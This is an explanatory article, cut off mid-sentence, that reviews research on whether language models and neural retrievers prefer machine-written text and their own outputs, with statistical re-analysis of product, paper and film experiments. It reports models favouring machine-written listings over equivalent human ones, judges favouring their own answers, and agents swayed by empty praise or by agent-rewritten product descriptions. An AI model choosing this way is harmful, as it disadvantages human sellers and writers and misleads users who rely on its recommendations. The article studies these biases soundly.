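# Do language models and neural retrievers prefer machine-written text, and is it their own text they prefer?

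## What is compared and which explanations compete

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. People now use these models to write product listings, abstracts and web pages, and also to read such text and recommend purchases, mark answers or rank search results. Researchers have begun to ask whether models used as readers favor machine-written text, and whether they favor their own text even more.

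Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant to choose between two listings for the same desk lamp. They describe the same features, but a person wrote one and a language model wrote the other, and neither is labeled with its source. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tests models on this kind of task. Under its prompt, the model must pick a single product even if the options are "more or less functionally identical".

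The assistant's task here is to choose a lamp, not to judge how well the listings are written. If it considered only the products, it would have no reason to prefer either listing, so over many such pairs, each shown in both orders, it should pick the model-written one about half the time. If it picks that one far more often, something in the wording is probably responsible.

The reason for the preference matters to the lamp's seller. If assistants in general favour machine prose, a seller who writes unaided loses sales until they pay for a model to do the writing. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) calls this cost a "gate tax". If each assistant favours prose from its own underlying model, the seller has to guess which assistant the buyer uses. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) points out that text tuned for one model would then do worse with the others.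 If the machine's listing is preferred only because it is clearer, the seller should write a clearer listing.

### Who writes, who chooses, who ranks

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", for example, "blue" is likely and "refrigerator" is not (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *N-gram Language Models*). To write, the model draws a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. (Real systems do the same with tokens, which are often pieces of words.) The model that wrote a text under test is called the *generator*.

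A *selector* is the model or person that chooses between two texts or between the things they describe. A *judge* is a language model with the narrower job of assessing how good a text is. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives a question and two unsigned answers, then picks one or declares a tie. In other experiments, the judge scores a single text from one to five. A judge that rewards good writing may be doing exactly what the user wanted, but an assistant that recommends a lamp because its listing is well written is treating the quality of the listing as the quality of the lamp.

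Both can show *position bias*, meaning that an option's place in the prompt affects whether the model picks it. Experimenters therefore usually present each pair twice, once in each order. This keeps order from favoring either text, but it can also hide part of a preference. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a selector that takes the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the remaining 20% takes the machine text nine times in ten. Across both orders, it picks the machine text 58% of the time (40% from position and 18% from content), even though it picks that text 90% of the time when it chooses by content.

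Search works differently, because running a large model over millions of passages for every query would cost too much. Older systems match words. A *neural retriever* is a trained network that scores how relevant each passage is to a query, and it can match by meaning. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, illustrate the gain with a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings, where the passage with the answer has the word "villain" instead. Their retriever uses two networks, called encoders. One turns every passage into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, which the system stores in advance. The other turns the query into a vector of the same length when it arrives. The score is the dot product of the two:

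$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

The retriever scores a passage by multiplying its vector and the query's vector number by number and adding up the results. For example, a query at (2, 1) gives a passage at (3, 0) a score of 2×3 + 1×0 = 6 and a passage at (1, 3) a score of 2×1 + 1×3 = 5, so the passage at (3, 0) ranks higher. Training adjusts the encoders until relevant passages tend to outscore irrelevant ones. A slower design passes the query and passage through one network together. According to the textbook chapter *Retrieval-Based Models*, this is more accurate but takes too much computation to run on a whole collection, so systems use it to reorder a short list.

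The dot product has no term for who wrote the passage, but any feature of the wording that changes the vector can change the score. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, define *source bias* as a retriever's tendency to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones of similar meaning. This kind of retriever doesn't write text, so it has none of its own to favour, and the question about retrievers is mostly whether they favour machine text in general. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, argue that these three roles need to be studied together, since one model may help write a page that a second ranks and a third assesses.

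### Three patterns and a rival explanation

"Preference" here means a regularity in choices and doesn't imply desire. To distinguish a preference for machine-written text in general from a preference for a model's own text, an experimenter can have several models write texts, then have the same models choose between each of these texts and a human-written one. The results go into a grid with a row for each generator and a column for each selector. Each cell holds an *LLM-win share*, the fraction of valid choices in which the selector picked the machine-written text.

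A *general machine-text preference* is a preference for text from any language model over human text. It should raise the overall rate in the grid above one half. Rows may differ because some generators write more appealing text, and columns may differ because some selectors prefer machine text more strongly, but no particular pairing of generator and selector should stand out beyond these differences.

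*Own-model preference* is the favour a model shows its own text beyond the text's general appeal and the selector's general leaning. It should raise the values on the diagonal of the grid, where the writer and selector are the same model. *Same-family preference* is favour for text from other models of the same vendor or lineage. It should produce extra wins where the writer and selector are different models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) leaves out own-model comparisons by design, so no judge in its panel scores its own output. All of these effects can be present in one grid at once.

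The rival explanation is that the machine text is better because it is clearer or more complete. Better text would also raise the values in the grid. If the machine text is better, people who don't know who wrote each text should also prefer it, about as often as the models do.

Suppose model A picks its own text over a person's 80% of the time. The invented figures below show four different situations in which this would be true.

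| Situation | A chooses, A wrote | B chooses, A wrote | A chooses, B wrote | B chooses, B wrote | People choose, A wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared preference, A's text appeals more | 80% | 80% | 65% | 65% | 40% |
| A leans harder toward all machine text | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Own-model preference | 80% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| A's text is better | 80% | 80% | 65% | 65% | 80% |

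Comparing how often A picks its own text and B's does not show whether A has a self-preference. Under the shared preference, A picks its own text 15 points more often than B's, but B also picks A's text 15 points more often than its own. Awuni and colleagues therefore compare how well A's text does with A as the judge and with other judges. This is enough to test for self-preference in their design because the models' answers compete only with one another and every judge distributes the same total of support.

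When machine text competes against human text, measuring a model's preference for its own text requires removing both the text's general appeal and the selector's general preference for machine text. Comparing how often A's listings win with A and with B as the selector removes only the first. If A prefers all machine text more strongly than B does, A's listings can win 80% of the time with A and 60% with B, even though A picks B's listings just as often as its own. In a complete grid, where every model is tested as a selector on every model's listings, comparing the average win rate on the diagonal, where models judge their own text, with the average off it removes both. Żatuchin isolates own-model preference this way. In the table, the difference is 15 points under own-model preference and zero in the other three situations.

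However, comparing two models from different vendors cannot show whether a model prefers its own text in particular or text from its model family in general. Either preference would lead model A to favour its own text over the other model's. Separating these preferences requires a second model from A's vendor, to test whether A favours that model's text as well.

The models' choices alone also can't show whether the machine-written text is better. The explanation that models share a preference for machine text and the explanation that the text is better have the same figures in all four model columns and differ only in the figures for people, so quality has to be measured independently of the models. Laurito and colleagues use people who choose blind. They reason that if the machine's prose is better, people should favor it too, so people's choices set a plausible upper limit on what quality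 can explain.

This check is sensible but imperfect. In their earlier version, Laurito and colleagues concede that the models might be "superhuman" at shopping, responding to signs of merit that people miss. People also have their own tastes, and may reject a good lamp because they dislike its advertising copy. An abstract's style is some evidence about the paper, because the abstract is a sample of the paper's writing, but a listing's style is hardly evidence about the lamp.

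Tasks with right answers allow a firmer test. Chen and colleagues call a judge's preference for its own answer *legitimate* when that answer is correct and the other is wrong, and *harmful* when its own answer is wrong and the other is correct. Even a harmful preference may not reflect a bias towards the judge's own text, because a judge that cannot solve the problem might have accepted any model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures only how much more the judge favours its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from another model of similar ability.

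For open-ended text, studies usually use an independent rating instead. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures bias as the difference between a judge's score for its own response and a "gold" judgment of that response. A judge that is lenient with all responses would look biased on this measure, so *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for how each judge scores other models' responses.

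In their worked example, two answers have the same reference quality of 0.5. The judge's rating rises by 0.8 for each unit of quality, so the other model's answer gets 0.40. The judge's own answer gets 0.65 because a self-bias of 0.25 is added. With the same bias, the gap between the two ratings would shrink if the judge's own answer were worse and grow if it were better.

### Perplexity and familiar text

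If quality does not account for everything, one candidate for the rest is familiarity. Researchers usually measure it by *perplexity*, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a given language model. For a text of $N$ words,

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A text's perplexity is calculated by taking the log of the probability that the model gave each word in its place, averaging the logs, reversing the sign and exponentiating the result. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

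Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language that has only the words red, green and blue, and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on this text, because it treats three options as equally likely at every step. Another model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. It assigns the whole text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, so its perplexity is 0.04096 to the power −1/5, or about 1.89. Perplexity therefore depends on the model as well as the text.

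Familiarity could underlie any of the three patterns. A model that writes by drawing likely words tends to produce text that is predictable by its own probabilities. If that text is about as predictable to every other model, a preference for low perplexity (high predictability) will look like a general preference for machine text. If the text is more predictable to models in the same family, or most predictable to the model that wrote it, the same preference will look like same-family or own-model preference. Familiarity is also hard to separate from quality, because a grammatical sentence usually has lower perplexity than the same sentence with a mistake in it.

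### A style or a known author

A model can favour its own text without identifying it as its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) define self-preference as favouring one's own outputs and self-recognition as the ability to tell them from humans' and other models' texts. They note that either can exist without the other. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model may write in a certain style because it treats that style as good, as a person might imitate an admired writer. The model would then be favouring the style, and would favour anyone else's text in that style equally.

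A selector may get the author's identity from a label in the prompt or infer it from the wording. Laurito and colleagues neither assume that selectors recognise the author nor test whether they do. They instead suggest a halo effect, in which machine prose makes a model more favourable to whatever the prose describes.

Experimenters can test these explanations separately by changing one factor at a time. If they keep the text the same and swap the author labels, any change in the judgments should come from a preference for a known author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also removes the prose. Its judges score sets of story constraints that models picked from a shared pool, so writing style can't affect the scores, although the picks still carry a recoverable trace of the model that made them.

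If a model's preference for a text disappears when the text is rewritten in another style, with no author named, the model may have preferred the original style, or it may have favoured the text because it recognised the author. The test can't separate these explanations, because rewriting changes the style and also removes the clues from which the model could have recognised the author.

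## Choices between products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues based their experiments on tests for hiring discrimination, in which economists send employers job applications that differ only in a sign of who the applicant is. In a 2007 experiment by Carlsson and Rooth, Swedish employers received identical applications under either Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names, so any difference in how they responded had to come from the name. Laurito and colleagues used products, scientific papers and films instead of job applicants. Each item was described once by a person and once by a language model, so the prose served the same purpose as the applicant's name.

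The analogy is loose because an experimenter can change the name on a letter and nothing else, but a new writer changes all the words, and perhaps also the facts, the length and the amount of praise. Much of the design is meant to keep these other things constant, which works better for some items than for others.

### Making the pairs

The products came from 109 listings on an e-commerce site. GPT-4 first reduced each human description to a structured list of features, leaving out the "flavor text". Each generator received the product's title and this list, but not the human description, so it worked from the same facts as the human seller, except any that GPT-4 left out. In the 2024 version of the paper, Laurito and colleagues print the prompt for an advertising description, which includes the instruction "Make it attractive to buyers".

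For the papers, the generator read each full text without its abstract and wrote a new abstract. The first machine abstracts were two or three times as long as the originals, so the researchers added a word limit that made the lengths roughly equal. They describe a collection of 100 papers, but Żatuchin finds only 93 in every run stored in their public repository.

The 250 films all date from before 2013, and their human-written plot summaries come from Wikipedia. For the films, the generator received only the title and year, so it had to write the plot from what it had learned in training and could omit a twist or invent one. The two summaries of a film may therefore differ in content as well as style.

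Five models both wrote the texts and acted as selectors: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The selection prompts imitate requests a user might make of an assistant: which product to recommend to a client, which of two papers to include in a literature review with room for only one, and which film to recommend for purchase. None is a request to judge which text is better written. Each selector received every pair in both orders, which gives about 220 trials on products, 186 on papers and 500 on films for nearly every combination of generator and selector.

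The selector answered in free text, and a second query then extracted the number of the chosen item. If it found no clear choice, the trial counted as invalid and was left out of the LLM-win share. Laurito and colleagues accepted invalid rates of up to about 30% and treated rates above 50% as a reason to adjust the prompt. Żatuchin counts 1,280 invalid trials against 21,828 valid ones, or about 5.5%, so excluding them hardly affects most of the results.

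It does matter for GPT-3.5 choosing between films, which gave no valid choice in 108 to 142 of its 500 trials with each generator. Żatuchin reports three runs in which this selector compared GPT-4's summaries with human ones:

| Invalid answers | LLM-win share | Machine text won (approx.) | Human text won (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54% | 258 | 220 |
| 94 | 66% | 268 | 138 |
| 142 (published run) | 70% | 251 | 107 |

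The last two columns follow from the first two. The machine text won about the same number of trials in each run, while the human text won roughly one fewer for every extra invalid answer. Dropping the invalid answers therefore made the preference for machine text look stronger in the published run. This combination is the least stable in the repository, though. Repeated runs of the same combination typically differ by only about one percentage point.

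### What the models and the people chose

Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same choices without knowing who had written each text. They saw only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the comparison with people covers two of the five generators. The table shows the share of choices that went to the machine-described item. The models' figures are averages over the selectors.

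| Text by | Items | Models | People | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The models favoured the machine's version in all six rows, but the gap between models and people is large only for products. On papers and films, people mostly favoured the machine text too, and for GPT-3.5's film texts they did so as often as the models. There is some variation among selectors and generators behind these averages (see the next section), but on products every selector chose the machine text more often than people did, by 26 to 59 points in Żatuchin's count.

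A gap between models and people can arise because models prefer the machine-written listing, because people prefer the human-written one, or both. Models chose GPT-4's listings at a rate 39 points above an even split and people at a rate 14 points below it, so the models' preference accounts for most of the gap. For GPT-3.5's listings, models were only 16 points above an even split and people were 21 points below, so people's preference for the human listings accounts for more than half of the gap.

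Selectors also differ in how strongly they prefer machine-written text, for reasons that may have little to do with taste. The 2024 version used only the two GPT models as generators but tried eight selectors. The smallest selector, Qwen1.5-4B, chose GPT-4's listings 53% of the time under the main prompt, while the other seven chose them 83% to 95% of the time. One of those seven was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at 84%, so the preference does not require a very large model.

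### Position and indecision

The invented selector from the previous section shows a 58% share for machine text, although it picks that text 90% of the time when it goes by content. The same arithmetic works for any selector that settles some choices by position. Let $d$ be the fraction of choices that position decides and $c$ the share of the remaining choices that go to the machine text. With both orders shown equally often, the observed share is

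$$s=\frac{d}{2}+(1-d)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{s-d/2}{1-d}.$$

The example puts $d$ at 0.8, which is high for a real model. Such a selector would take the first item in 90% of all trials, whereas the highest first-item rate in Laurito and colleagues' tables is 73%, for Llama on products and GPT-4 on films. Those tables cover only GPT-4's descriptions. Żatuchin finds first-item rates from 11% to 92% in 27 runs that recorded positions, so some selectors tended to take the second item. In the median run, order decided 40% of the items. If a selector with $d=0.4$ picks the machine text in 70% of all trials, it picks it in 83% of the trials that content decides.

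Laurito and colleagues interpret this as hiding the true preference, which may be stronger than the published shares. Alternatively, a model may choose by position when it has no preference between the two descriptions, because the prompts don't allow a tie. In that case, the 58% is a fair summary of a selector that is usually indifferent, and the 90% describes only the minority of pairs on which it had a preference.

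People, unlike the models, could say that they had no preference. In the 2024 version's counts, people chose GPT-4's listing 59 times, the human's 138 times and neither 17 times. Laurito and colleagues report a share of 28% for the machine, which is 59 divided by all 214 answers, so they count undecided answers against the machine. For the models, they drop invalid answers, and when a model picks by position, they count half of those picks for the machine.

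If only decided answers count, the share of people's choices that went to machine-written product text rises to 30% for GPT-4 and 34% for GPT-3.5, still more than 30 points below the models' shares. For paper abstracts, it rises from 60% to 65% and from 46% to 53%. The eight selectors in that version averaged 73% and 58% on the same abstracts, so the gaps shrink from 13 points to about 8 and from 12 to about 5. The published article gives slightly different shares for people (36% rather than 28% on GPT-4's listings, for instance), but the differences would not change these conclusions.

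### From a gap to a bias

Laurito and colleagues need an argument to get from these numbers to the word "bias", and they set it out with some care. It goes roughly like this:

1. Both texts in a pair present the same item with equivalent content, and the prompt asks for a choice of item.
2. A selector that keeps choosing the machine-described item is therefore either treating the prose as evidence that the item is better, or favouring machine authorship for its own sake, which is not the task.
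3. The style of a description is normally poor evidence about the thing described, so both habits are presumably defects.
4. The choices of people who don't know the author set a plausible upper limit on what real quality explains.
5. Models choose those items more often than people do.

They conclude that the excess is plausibly a bias. They also call it potential discrimination, in the narrow sense of a consequential pattern of choices that correlates with who the candidates are but with nothing else relevant to the choice.

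The assumption of equivalent content is weakest for films, because the generators never received the plot. For products, the facts are close to equal, but the listings may differ in how hard they sell. The researchers noticed early on that their machine listings were overstated compared with human ones, and in the 2024 version they tried a plainer prompt that omitted the product's title and the instruction to attract buyers. Averaged over the eight selectors, the share of choices favouring GPT-4's listings stayed at 83%, while GPT-3.5's share fell from about 67% to 61%. The instruction to attract buyers therefore explains little of GPT-4's success, though a model asked for a "product listing" may well write sales copy anyway.

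Separate evidence indicates that sales copy works on models. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) examines AI agents that choose a tool, such as a weather service, from a directory in which providers describe their own tools. In its main experiment, several phrases of empty praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised the praised tool's share of selections by about 43 percentage points in both models. Agents gave checkable claims no more weight than praise. In an earlier exploratory study, all five models tested favoured sales copy over a neutral description.

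An enthusiastic tone would explain much of the table above. Advertising leaves more room for praise than an abstract or a plot summary does, and models' and people's choices differ most for products. Perhaps the same enthusiasm attracts the models and puts people off. That would still be a defect in a shopping assistant, but not a preference for machine text as such, because a human copywriter could win the same sales with equally gushing listings. Nobody appears to have measured the tone of Laurito and colleagues' texts, though they recommend comparing the two writing styles statistically as a next step.

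Apart from any difference in taste or insight between people and models, using people as an upper limit is also a problem because the test included very few people. The researchers recruited assistants of diverse backgrounds through an online job board, not actual shoppers or scholars looking for papers, and they call the test preliminary and "not definitive".

Hundreds of choices from six people are weaker evidence than hundreds of choices from different people, because each person brings the same taste to every pair. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate at which individuals choose machine text has a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of six people then has a standard error of 15/√6, or about 6 points, and a 95% confidence interval of about ±16 points, however many pairs each person judges. The gaps of 53 and 37 points on products would easily exceed that margin. The 17-point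 gap on GPT-4's abstracts would barely exceed it, and the gaps of 11 and 12 points would not.

In 2024 Laurito and colleagues made much the same distinction. They concluded that the product experiment showed discrimination but called the results for papers "inconclusive", since the models might simply write better abstracts than scientists do. The published article adds the films and finds "strong evidence" for the bias overall, but still calls for larger human tests. The earlier, more divided conclusion fits the results better, because nearly all the evidence for bias comes from the products. For papers and films, a difference in quality could explain most of the models' choices.

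A selector might favour machine prose because it penalises signs of social background in human prose. Human writing carries traces of the writer's class, region, ethnicity or first language, and language models respond to them. Laurito and colleagues cite Hofmann and others (2024), who found that models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. Machine prose mostly lacks these traces, so it might be chosen simply because some human texts are marked down. Laurito and colleagues think it likely that both this and a distinct reaction to machine prose are at work, but they can't separate the two with their data. One test would be to have people rewrite the human texts in a standard professional register. If the machine's advantage disappeared, social markers or lack of polish would be the likelier cause.

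### A letter and a reply

Two months after the article appeared, the same journal published a letter about it, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025). Yu finds the central result compelling but questions its interpretation. Because the prompts never identify who wrote each text, the models may be responding to surface patterns of style that current systems favour. Yu calls this "style-based overfitting", as opposed to a bias against a group.

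Yu next objects that human text may look less polished than the models' fluent, concise writing even when the substance is equal, especially if amateurs wrote it. Yu proposes adding texts by expert writers or controlling for prose quality. Yu also questions whether the preference is a fault. If training teaches models to imitate effective communication, a preference for such writing may reflect efficiency rather than prejudice, and it is unclear whether the remedy is to correct the models or to give more people access to them.

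Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in the same issue, in *Reply to Yu et al.*, that their human texts are real listings, abstracts and Wikipedia summaries. They describe the listings and abstracts as typically expert-written, because sellers often hire professionals and academics work hard on their abstracts. This is convincing for abstracts, but the claim about listings fits poorly with the original article, which describes them as classified ads whose authors come from the "user-base of an e-commerce site". What sellers often do also does not establish who wrote these 109 listings. An independent rating of the prose would be better evidence than either description.

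Kulveit and colleagues concede that identity is mainly a useful way to think about the design and its implications, and that one can equally well describe the models as reacting to a characteristic "AI style". They maintain that reacting to style is still a mistake, and that describing it this way doesn't help the person who wrote the losing listing. They seem right about the harm. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because learning to write in that style could help a person only if the models are reacting to the style rather than to the writer's identity.

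Their answer on efficiency depends on defining bias as the amount by which the models' preference exceeds people's. Whether writing is effective depends on who reads it. If the readers that count are people, then the models favor machine-written listings too much. Machine prose is more effective almost by definition if the readers that count are models, but that is the situation the authors are worried about. The argument is sound, but it depends entirely on the human baseline, which both sides agree needs more people.

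### Newer models

All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Outside résumé screening, which a later section covers, no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. Żatuchin published a re-analysis of the original data in October 2026 but made no claim about later models. It is therefore unclear whether a current assistant would still choose the machine-written listing nine times in ten.

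The nearest test on 2025 models is a simulated shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked one of eight Amazon products, with prices, ratings and reviews on display. A second AI agent, acting for one seller, then rewrote that seller's product description using competitors' sales data. One round of rewriting raised the product's market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was shopping. The increase was statistically significant in a quarter of the experiments.

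So a machine's choice of words still influences newer models, but these figures can't be compared with the 89% above. The seller's agent was trying to win sales and had market data, so the gain may come from better targeting, and the study didn't compare it with a human who had the same data and aim. The setting is closer to real shopping, though. Laurito and colleagues paired two descriptions of the same product, which left the selector with little but the wording to go on. Here the selector chose among eight different products at different prices, so product and price could also affect the choice. Position remained a strong influence too. All three models favoured the top row of the page, and telling them to ignore position made little difference.

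*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports a preference that seems closer to the original one, in small newer models such as Google's Gemma 3. When these models compared human and machine summaries, they rarely chose the human one. For most of them, the preference for the machine summary weakened as it shared more word sequences with human-written summaries, which suggests that wording is the cause. However, the models were judging the summaries themselves, so a preference for machine wording is easier to defend here than in a recommendation of a lamp or a film.

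### Two predicted harms

Laurito and colleagues make two predictions about how such a preference would affect an economy. Their experiments, which included no sellers, prices or repeated trade, did not test either prediction.

The more conservative prediction is a gate tax, meaning that people would have to pay for a good writing model to avoid being passed over by a language model that prefers machine-written text. Firms and institutions already receive more applications, proposals and listings than they can read, and the authors expect them to use language models to help with the sorting. The tax would widen the divide between people who can pay for a good writing model and people who cannot. The authors also count the payment itself as a harm, because people would be spending money only to avoid an assistant's mistake. If social markers in human prose are part of the cause of the preference,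 the penalty may be heaviest for the people with least access to the best models.

The results give this some support. The models chose GPT-4's listings 89% of the time and GPT-3.5's only 66% of the time, so a seller with the weaker writing model would have gained much less. The size of the tax depends on what access to a good model costs and how much a description matters when price and reviews also differ. Results from the simulated shop suggest that the description has a smaller effect in that case.

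Sellers may already be writing for AI readers. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) finds that listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers, contained significantly more machine-usable information after the release of ChatGPT. But the increase could also have occurred simply because sellers started using ChatGPT to write their listings to save time.

The authors call their other prediction speculative. In it, AI agents trade on their own account or for the companies that own the models, and the best models are closed to everyone else. Agents that favour machine-written proposals would increasingly deal with one another, gradually marginalising human traders. The disadvantage would build up, they suggest, as lost sales reduced people's access to capital and networks of agents that mostly trade among themselves became harder to enter. Once people as a group were doing worse,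 an agent may also have statistical grounds for avoiding them.

A classic reply to such predictions is the economist Gary Becker's argument that under perfect competition, biased employers lose out over time because they pass up good workers whom their rivals can hire. By the same logic, an agent that turns down good offers because a person wrote them should lose money to one that does not. Laurito and colleagues answer that bias can persist in later economic models, which allow for market friction and imperfectly rational actors. Becker's mechanism also requires unbiased competitors, and there will be few of them if nearly all agents run on models with the same bias.

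## Own-model preference separated from shared preference

Laurito and colleagues' grids for products, papers and films each have five diagonal cells, in which a model compared its own text with a person's. Laurito and colleagues did not test whether these cells stand out from the others, but Żatuchin did, after rebuilding the grids from the win and loss counts in the public repository. All 75 rebuilt cells match the published shares.

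### Taking a grid apart

Żatuchin fits the same model to each grid:

$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+e_{ij}$$

$y_{ij}$ is the LLM-win share when selector $j$ compares generator $i$'s text with the human text, and $\mu$ is the overall level. $a_i$ is the general appeal of generator $i$'s text, and $b_j$ is selector $j$'s general leaning towards machine text. The bracket $[i=j]$ equals 1 when the generator and the selector are the same model and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the extra share that models give their own text. $e_{ij}$ is the residual for each generator-selector pair.

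An invented example with three models shows what this does. The figures in brackets belong to a second version of the example.

| Text by | A chooses | B chooses | C chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 (0.95) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 (0.85) | 0.75 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 (0.75) |

In the first version, every selector picks A's text over a person's 85% of the time, B's 75% and C's 65%. Each model picks its own text more than half the time, but the other models pick that text just as often, so these rates don't show that any model favours its own work. When a complete grid has one own-model cell in each row and column, the least-squares estimate of $\gamma$ is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells. Here both averages are 0.75, so $\gamma=0$.

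The second version adds 0.10 to each diagonal cell. The diagonal now averages 0.85 and the other cells still average 0.75, so $\gamma=0.10$.

A selector's general preference for machine text also cancels out of $\gamma$. If A chose machine text 10 percentage points more often, whichever model wrote it, every cell in A's column would rise by 0.10. That column holds one of the three diagonal cells and two of the six others, so both averages would rise by 0.033 and $\gamma$ would not change.

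### Shuffling the names

Some gap between the two averages will appear by chance. To find out how large, Żatuchin reassigns the selectors' names in every possible way and recalculates $\gamma$ each time. For example, one reassignment treats Llama's column as the "own" column for GPT-4's text. If models do favour their own text, the true assignment should give a larger $\gamma$ than nearly all the false ones.

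Three selectors allow six assignments. In the second version of the example, the true assignment gives $\gamma=0.10$, the three that leave one model in its place give 0, and the two that move every model give −0.05. Only the true assignment gives a $\gamma$ as high as 0.10, so $p=1/6$. Three models can't give a smaller $p$, however strong the preference. Five selectors allow 5! = 120 assignments, so the smallest possible $p$ is 1/120, or about 0.008.

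The table below gives the results for the real grids. The last column shows a separate term for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choosing each other's text, included because OpenAI makes both.

| Items | Own-model cells | Other cells | γ | 95% interval | One-sided p | Same-vendor term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 | 0.24 | −0.012 |
| Papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 | 0.74 | −0.016 |
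| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 | 0.07 | −0.039 |
| All three | – | – | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 | 0.14 | −0.022 |

For the three grids together, 17 of the 120 assignments do at least as well as the true one. In 4 of the 15 rows, the model that wrote the text selected it more often than any other selector did, and chance would give 3. The best estimate of the own-model premium is about 2 points, far smaller than the differences between generators. Within a grid, the most appealing generator's text beats the least appealing one's by 18 to 26 points across all selectors.

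The same-vendor term is negative in all three grids, so these data give no sign that OpenAI's two models favour each other. The test could hardly have detected such a preference, because it rests on two cells per grid and the two models also differ in strength. In the film grid, one of those cells is GPT-3.5 choosing between GPT-4's summaries and human ones, where the share varied between 54% and 70% across three runs. Żatuchin uses the published run, which has the highest share, so either of the other runs would have made the film term more negative.

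A $\gamma$ near zero also doesn't rule out that some models favour their own text, because $\gamma$ is an average over five models. If one model favoured its own text by 10 points and another disfavoured its own by 10, the two would cancel out.

### Why thousands of trials prove so little

Żatuchin's permutation test and regression give different strengths of evidence for own-model preference, though both use the same 21,828 valid trials. The permutation test gives $p=0.14$. In the regression, which uses the counts for individual items, the pooled own-model term is 3.9 standard errors above zero, and chance would produce a result that extreme about once in ten thousand times.

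The two disagree because particular pairings of models have quirks. For example, something in how Llama ends its plot summaries might make Mixtral choose them more often. That quirk would affect all 500 trials of the pairing, and another 500 would only measure it more precisely. When a quirk falls on a diagonal cell, where a model judges its own text, the regression counts it as own-model preference supported by hundreds of observations. But each grid has only five such cells, just as the human comparison had only six people per kind of item, however many pairs they judged.

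These quirks are large for films, where cells differ from the model's prediction by about 6.3 points, compared with the 2.2 or so expected from random variation between trials. The regression's striking result also comes only from films, since its own-model term is slightly negative for products and papers.

### Position on the diagonal

Position bias pulls a cell's value towards one half. It could therefore hide own-model preference if the bias were stronger when models compare their own text, or make such a preference seem to exist if the bias were weaker. Żatuchin could check this in four rows, where the repository recorded which position the selectors chose.

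Presentation order lowered Llama 3.1's apparent preference for its own text and raised Mixtral's. When Llama compared its own product listings with human ones, order decided 72% of the items, against 26% when the other models compared the same listings. Llama therefore chose its own text at a rate 19.5 percentage points below the other models' average. Without the items that order decided, its rate was 1.9 points above their average. Mixtral chose its own listings at a rate 12.1 points above the other models' average, which fell to 0.2 points above without those items.

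Żatuchin concludes that position bias does not depend on whose text the model is reading, since order decided 42% of items in these rows when models judged their own text (the diagonal) and 41% when they judged another model's. This conclusion seems too strong, because there are only four rows and the averages agree partly because two large differences cancel. Better evidence against own-model preference is that none of the four rows shows a sizeable own-model advantage among the items that content decided. For GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, the difference is negative. However, comparing cells within a row controls for the text's appeal but not for the selector's general leaning.

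### What the design could have found

To check whether the permutation test could have detected a real effect, Żatuchin simulated the experiment many times with a known premium on the diagonal and counted how often the test found it. With the three grids together, the test detects a premium of 0.034 in 80% of simulations and one of 0.05 in 97%. The null result therefore makes a shared premium of 0.05 or more unlikely, but the data can't distinguish a premium of 0.02 from none.

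The test is weaker for films alone than the pooled figure suggests. It would detect a premium of 0.05 only 42% of the time, and it reaches 80% power only for a premium of 0.085 or more. The estimate for films is +0.054 and its interval extends to 0.121, so own-model preference in the choice of films remains an open question.

The formula for the standard error indicates how to do better:

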